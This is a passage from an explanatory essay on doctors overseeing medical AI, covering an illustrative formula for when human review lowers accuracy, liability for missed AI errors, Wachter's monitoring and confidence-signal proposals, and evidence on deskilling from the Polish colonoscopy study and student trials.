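A doctor who wrongly overrules a few good answers can cancel out the benefit of the errors that the doctor fixes, and a short formula shows when this happens. The following calculation is illustrative, and its figures are invented. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *c* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *o* the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly overrides. The accuracy of the doctor and AI together is then:

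*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

The first part counts the correct answers that the doctor leaves alone, and the second counts the errors that the doctor fixes. Suppose the doctor corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, review raises accuracy to about 84 per cent. If the AI is right 95 per cent of the time, the same doctor lowers accuracy to about 93 per cent. Review stops helping once the AI's accuracy passes *c*/(*c* + *o*), which here is about 91 per cent.

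A doctor with complete automation bias accepts every AI answer, so *c* and *o* are both zero, and the review takes time without making the pair more accurate than the AI alone. Algorithm aversion, which worries Emanuel, raises *o*. A better AI may also lower *c*, because its remaining errors are harder to spot and the doctor no longer expects them. If *c* falls to 20 per cent while *o* stays at 5 per cent, review reduces accuracy once the AI is right more than 80 per cent of the time.

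Nobody has reliable values of *c* and *o* for ordinary practice. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a survey of earlier reviews, cites Wang and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis of clinicians working with LLMs. Some results favoured the combination, but the pooled estimates were too imprecise to show that it would help in a new setting.

### Who is responsible for a missed error?

A doctor who misses an AI's error may be sued for it. Wachter told Health Populi that when he discussed this with Michelle Mello, a Stanford expert on health law, she asked whether it was fair to the doctor. As he recounted her objection, the AI seems human, "was right the last 20 times" and the doctor has come to trust it, but then it makes a serious error and the patient sues the doctor.

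Twenty correct answers in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they may seem. An AI that is wrong one time in 20 will still get 20 in a row right about 36 per cent of the time. Even a careful doctor can therefore come to trust a mediocre system through ordinary experience.

The threat of a lawsuit may not make the doctor a better reviewer either. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's judgment may put the patient through unnecessary and harmful care. A doctor who overrides it must document why, and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right. Deferring to the AI can therefore be safer for the doctor even when it is worse for the patient. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* cites research in which people consistently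 saw physicians as more liable for AI-related harm than hospitals, vendors or regulators.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The association wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harmful errors made by products they require doctors to use. It gives the example of a plausible AI recommendation, based on incomplete laboratory results, that the physician may be unable to verify.

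Existing contracts can protect developers from liability by leaving final medical decisions to doctors. Bettelheim and Owens mention an Alabama wrongful-death case in which the developer of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities avoided liability because its licensing agreement did this.

The association's proposal would largely resolve Mello's objection and give companies a stronger reason to fix their software. But much depends on what "as intended" means. If a company instructs doctors to verify every answer, it could argue that a doctor who missed an error had not used the product as intended, and the protection would disappear in the cases it was meant for. A very broad protection, though, would give doctors less reason to check the software's answers.

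### What Wachter would do instead

Wachter does not think a doctor can or should review everything. He told KFF in May 2026 that hospitals will have hundreds of AI tools, and that a quality department that pulls 100 charts to check a tool will not keep up. A tool can also work on its first day and deteriorate later because the patients or the medical evidence have changed. He concluded that the only practical answer is probably "AI monitoring AI". He expects doctors and nurses to have some sense when a tool is malfunctioning, but said "I wouldn't completely rely on it".

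Monitoring across many patients can reveal faults that are almost invisible in a single case. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others. It had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's physical environment. A doctor looking at one X-ray would have little chance of noticing this, but comparing results between hospitals would expose it. The article summarises the work of W. Nicholson Price, a law professor who wants regulators to test how AI performs with minimal clinician oversight, and wants experts to audit random samples afterwards.

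But a monitoring AI can make the same errors it is supposed to find. Two models trained on similar text may have the same gaps, and two models that read the same patient record may both rely on a false entry, as the barcode scan did in 2013. A monitor is more useful if it has information that the first AI lacked, such as whether the patient recovered. Because that outcome is known late, it mainly helps protect later patients.

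Wachter also expects AI to indicate how certain it is. When asked what doctors' work might look like by 2035 or 2040, he imagined recommendations in green when the AI is sure and in yellow when a human should pay close attention. Some early evidence supports this idea. Axios' *In AI we trust* (2019) reported that Stanford physicians made fewer mistakes when they saw an accuracy estimate along with a recommendation.

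Such a signal could help the doctor in the illustrative calculation. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right. It marks 800 cases green, of which 792 are right, and 200 yellow, of which 158 are right. The number of correct answers rises to about 963 if the doctor reviews only the yellow cases, but falls to about 928 if the doctor reviews all 1,000. If the colours are meaningless, so that yellow cases are as likely to be right as green ones, reviewing only the yellow cases lowers the number to about 946. Even with the good signal, eight wrong answers marked green reach patients, and the colour may discourage anyone from questioning them.

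An LLM's tone can't replace a tested signal, because an LLM can sound polished when it is wrong. GPT-3.5, for example, wrote a polished letter requesting a blood thinner for insomnia. Hospitals would have to check that green answers are right as often as promised, including for unusual patients. This fits Wachter's general view of trust. He told KFF that doctors need evidence that an AI is reliable more than they need an explanation of its reasoning, just as he uses Tylenol because he knows it works, though he can't explain how.

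Wachter still expects a human in the loop for high-stakes decisions, such as starting chemotherapy, operating or moving a patient to intensive care. This focuses attention where mistakes do the most harm, but it does not remove automation bias. A doctor may approve a green recommendation for chemotherapy as readily as one for a routine blood test.

AI can also check the doctor's work. People interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* favoured tools that look for errors in human reviews of scans over tools that demand constant human attention. Wachter wants trainees to ask the AI, after naming a diagnosis, whether they have missed anything that might kill the patient. If the AI overlooks something too, the trainee still has the original diagnosis to work from. But a false alarm can lead to needless tests.

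Wachter would remove the human reviewer for some simple tasks, deciding case by case which ones. His example is Utah's trial of AI that renews prescriptions. He told KFF that neither patients nor doctors generally want a visit for a refill. A refill is also easier than a new prescription because someone has already chosen the drug. But relying on patients to report reactions would miss harm they cannot feel, such as slowly worsening kidney function, so a safe scheme would need other checks.

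The Waymo he rides in works on the same principle, since nobody expects the passenger to watch the road. Wachter said the cars had driven more than 100 million miles without a fatality, and he considers the evidence that they are safer than human-driven cars "incontrovertible". Such evidence will be harder to collect in medicine because a wrong diagnosis, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed for months, and someone has to follow up the patient to find it.

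Greater autonomy also creates a danger that checking individual answers would not remove. When KFF's host asked in May 2026 what kept him up at night, Wachter named deepfakes and security, and said hallucinations worried him less. He fears that a hacker could alter the algorithm in an insulin pump or defibrillator, and that a fake video could show a trusted doctor telling people not to get vaccinated.

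## Will doctors who rely on AI lose their skills, or never gain them?

Deskilling would leave experienced doctors less able to catch an AI's mistakes. Students who have AI from their first day may never learn to diagnose, which medical educators call never-skilling. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) adds a third term, "mis-skilling", for learning the wrong lessons from a flawed tool.

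Wachter doesn't mind some deskilling. In *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges, he said he no longer knows how to read a map, "and that's fine". But AI tools are not always available, so he wants doctors to stay sharp. He suggests AI tools that periodically test or coach their users, similar to the simulator tests that airline pilots, who rely on autopilot, must pass every six months.

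Never-skilling is harder to deal with than deskilling. Doctors who have lost a skill still remember what competent work looks like and may regain the skill with practice. Students don't have that memory, and their teachers must decide years ahead which skills they will need. In AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, Wachter said that a medical student is betting on what a physician's life will be like in 30 years, which nobody knows.

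### Why he wants students to learn diagnosis

Drawing on his own use of an LLM, Wachter told KFF that an expert knows what to ask, how to follow up, and when to ask the AI whether it is sure, and can dismiss a foolish suggestion. Doctors acquire this ability by learning to diagnose. If schools stopped teaching them diagnosis because AI can do it, he said, "essentially we'll turn them back into laypeople", and he thinks the tools are not ready for laypeople to use effectively.

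Some of the practice looks like drudgery. Typing his own notes sometimes reminded Wachter of a question he had forgotten to ask, and an AI scribe removes that reminder. He has also seen technology end a form of teaching. In *AI and the Biggest Experiment in Medicine*, an episode of the podcast The Doctor's Art, he recalled that his team used to finish its rounds in the radiology department, where an expert put up a chest X-ray and asked what they thought was going on. Once doctors could see the images without going there, they stopped going, which nobody had predicted.

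Rachael Bedard draws the same contrast between experts and beginners in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026). Some evidence supports the claim that experts get more from AI. AAMC describes a Danish study in which AI raised experienced doctors' detection of bowel tumours by more than 12 per cent but did not significantly help inexperienced ones. However, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer, concludes that such tools seem to help doctors at every level of experience. Expertise also doesn't fully protect doctors from AI's mistakes. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, and an expert who dismisses odd suggestions will occasionally dismiss a correct one.

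### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the live video. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

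In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while the doctors got used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

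Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Wachter called the result sobering and told AAMC that the tool "became something of a crutch".

The fall may have other explanations. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the doctors may have been tired or short of time. The researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long each doctor took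 to withdraw the camera, when most of the searching happens. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7 per cent, also had the largest fall, as one would expect if its first figure had been unusually high by chance.

The results from days when the AI was on also give reason to doubt that lost skill is the whole explanation. Doctors' detection rate on those days was 25.3 per cent, lower than before they had AI. Earlier randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so it should have made up for much of any lost skill. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would have lowered detection with or without AI. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation, that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped.

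*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. The objection is weak for the first measure, the average number of adenomas per examination. That average fell by about 20 per cent, nearly the same proportion as the main measure, but it varied too much between patients for the fall to be statistically significant. The second measure, the number of advanced adenomas, hardly changed. Advanced adenomas are the most dangerous kind, so the harm to patients may have been smaller than the headline figure suggests, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a sizeable change.

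Researchers elsewhere have not found this decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed doctors for three years at one Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI. Across 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not fall, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, cautions that the team included developers of the AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also cites a prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss of skill.

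Osmani doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. A habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but a missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way.

The Polish study is only indirect evidence about LLMs. Looking for adenomas takes sustained attention to a moving picture, whereas making a diagnosis involves asking questions, remembering diseases and weighing findings. A doctor who consults an LLM also has to summarise the case first, which keeps part of the skill in use. That practice would be lost if software read the whole record and suggested a diagnosis unprompted, as Wachter expects it to. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that searched for direct evidence about clinicians' skills after exposure to AI, identified only the Polish study. All the doctors in that study were veterans,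 so it provides no evidence about never-skilling.

### What students learn from LLMs

An LLM can improve a student's answers without teaching the student anything. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial, 68 students diagnosed three written cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o put the right diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those with only traditional resources. The students with ChatGPT-4o also did better than the LLM alone.

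This fits poorly with Wachter's view, because the students were not experts and still benefited greatly from the LLM. But the cases were vignettes, so the students did not have to work out which facts mattered. The researchers also tested the students only while they were using the LLM, so the study doesn't show what they could do later without it.

Another trial supports his view of novices. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 111 inexperienced medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. With misleading explanations, the students' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right.

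In the small pilot study *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 second-year students prepared some pathology cases with a custom chatbot and others without it. Teachers rated their preparation and discussion higher when they had used the chatbot, but a later test of what they remembered showed no significant difference. Of the 26 students who left comments, 16 said preparing with the chatbot took longer, so for them it was hardly a shortcut.

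Some of the clearest evidence that beginners can miss out on learning comes from programming. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 participants. Novice software engineers with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially when they used the AI passively. They also did not save significant time.

Medicine lacks a comparable result. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, which summarizes a 2026 *Nature Medicine* paper by Ke and colleagues, describes never-skilling as a model of a risk, without direct causal evidence in clinical trainees. To get that evidence, researchers would have to train some students with AI and others without it, then test them all without it.

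### How Wachter would train doctors

Ke and colleagues also distinguish tools that provide a diagnosis from tools that ask questions and give feedback. The latter may support reasoning. Wachter's advice that trainees name a diagnosis before consulting AI rests on a similar distinction. He compares it to writing a draft and then asking an LLM to criticise it, which probably makes the writer better, whereas having the LLM write the draft probably makes the writer worse. He would like tools to withhold their answer until the trainee has committed to a diagnosis. Studies in which early advice made doctors more accurate do not settle whether trainees should get advice early, because trainees may learn more from a method that makes their answers less accurate in the short term.

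For experienced doctors, he similarly suggests that the AI could occasionally prompt them for their opinion before giving its own, or that hospitals could turn the tools off from time to time. Some students already limit their own use of AI, and one told him, "I'm going to be an AI vegan." He was pleased but told AAMC that medical schools can't depend on students to do this themselves.

Wachter also wants educators to help decide which tools trainees get. Until recently, the UCSF committees that approved AI tools consisted of clinical leaders, who asked whether a scribe was good enough to switch on. They now include someone from education, who can ask whether the scribe is good for students. Wachter told KevinMD that students might write 50 notes before they get a scribe. He told KFF that they might wait a year or until they pass a competence test. A test seems the better rule, since some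 students will need more than 50 notes and others fewer.

AI could also improve teaching. Wachter seldom has time to watch a student interview a patient, so he judges the interview by how the student presents the case afterwards. He compares this to having someone play a piano concerto elsewhere and then describe how it sounded. With the patient's permission, AI could listen to the interview and give the student feedback. It could also track the diseases each trainee has seen and arrange simulated cases of those they have missed, such as lupus for someone who has seen plenty of heart failure. He admits that such tailored education has been "around the corner" for twenty years.

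In 2025 Wachter chaired a national conference on medical education and AI, where he looked for agreement on what schools could stop teaching to make room for new lessons. The only topic everyone agreed to drop was the Krebs cycle, the chemical reactions that cells use to release energy. Wachter would cut a little more. He doubts that students need to know how ten different seizure drugs work, which doctors can look up when they need to. But he thinks students must know to ask a breathless patient about swollen legs, a question they can't look up if it never occurs to them.

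### If AI no longer needs an expert

Emanuel and his co-authors cite deskilling as a reason to let AI work alone, while Wachter cites it as a reason to protect training. Both sides can accept that reliance on AI erodes skill, but they disagree about how long medicine will need doctors who can check the AI.

A student who started medical school in 2026 will typically finish training in internal medicine in about 2033, three years after Emanuel expects autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work. If he is right, part of that training will prepare the student for tasks that AI does better. But if schools stop teaching diagnosis and he turns out to be wrong, hospitals will lack doctors who can supervise the AI, and training new ones will take years. That seems much worse than teaching some skills that doctors won't need, so schools have a good reason to keep teaching diagnosis for now. Wachter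 told KevinMD, however, that a time when students no longer need diagnostic reasoning "may come, in which case we probably are out of a job".

Similar worries in medicine have faded before. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once feared that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the newer techniques can handle many of those complications. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an editorial, makes a similar point about calculators, which did not ruin children's mathematics as some had feared. But it adds that the comparison may not hold for AI, which is moving into judgment and interpretation. Even in Chehade's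 example, some surgeons still had to know the old operation for many years.

Withholding AI to protect training also has drawbacks. Wachter concedes that it is "a little tricky" to withhold the best tools from trainees, and his criticism of existing care makes doing so harder to defend. He calls the status quo in health care "immoral" and says that refusing AI because it is frightening is a harmful choice. If a student's first diagnosis decided a patient's treatment, the rheumatology results would make it very hard to justify withholding an LLM. But in a teaching hospital, a senior doctor can review the case and consult the AI before treatment starts, so the patient loses little from the trainee's unaided attempt, except in an emergency. Withholding a scribe mostly takes up time that the trainee might have spent with patients.

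Wachter's remedies may not be enough if AI changes which patients doctors see. He expects it to take over the easier work, and he warned KevinMD that a day of nothing but difficult patients could make a doctor's job "even more hellish". Losing the easy cases could be worse for beginners, who usually learn from them before they try complicated ones. Medical schools might then need simulated patients for simple conditions such as high blood pressure, as well as for complicated ones such as lupus.
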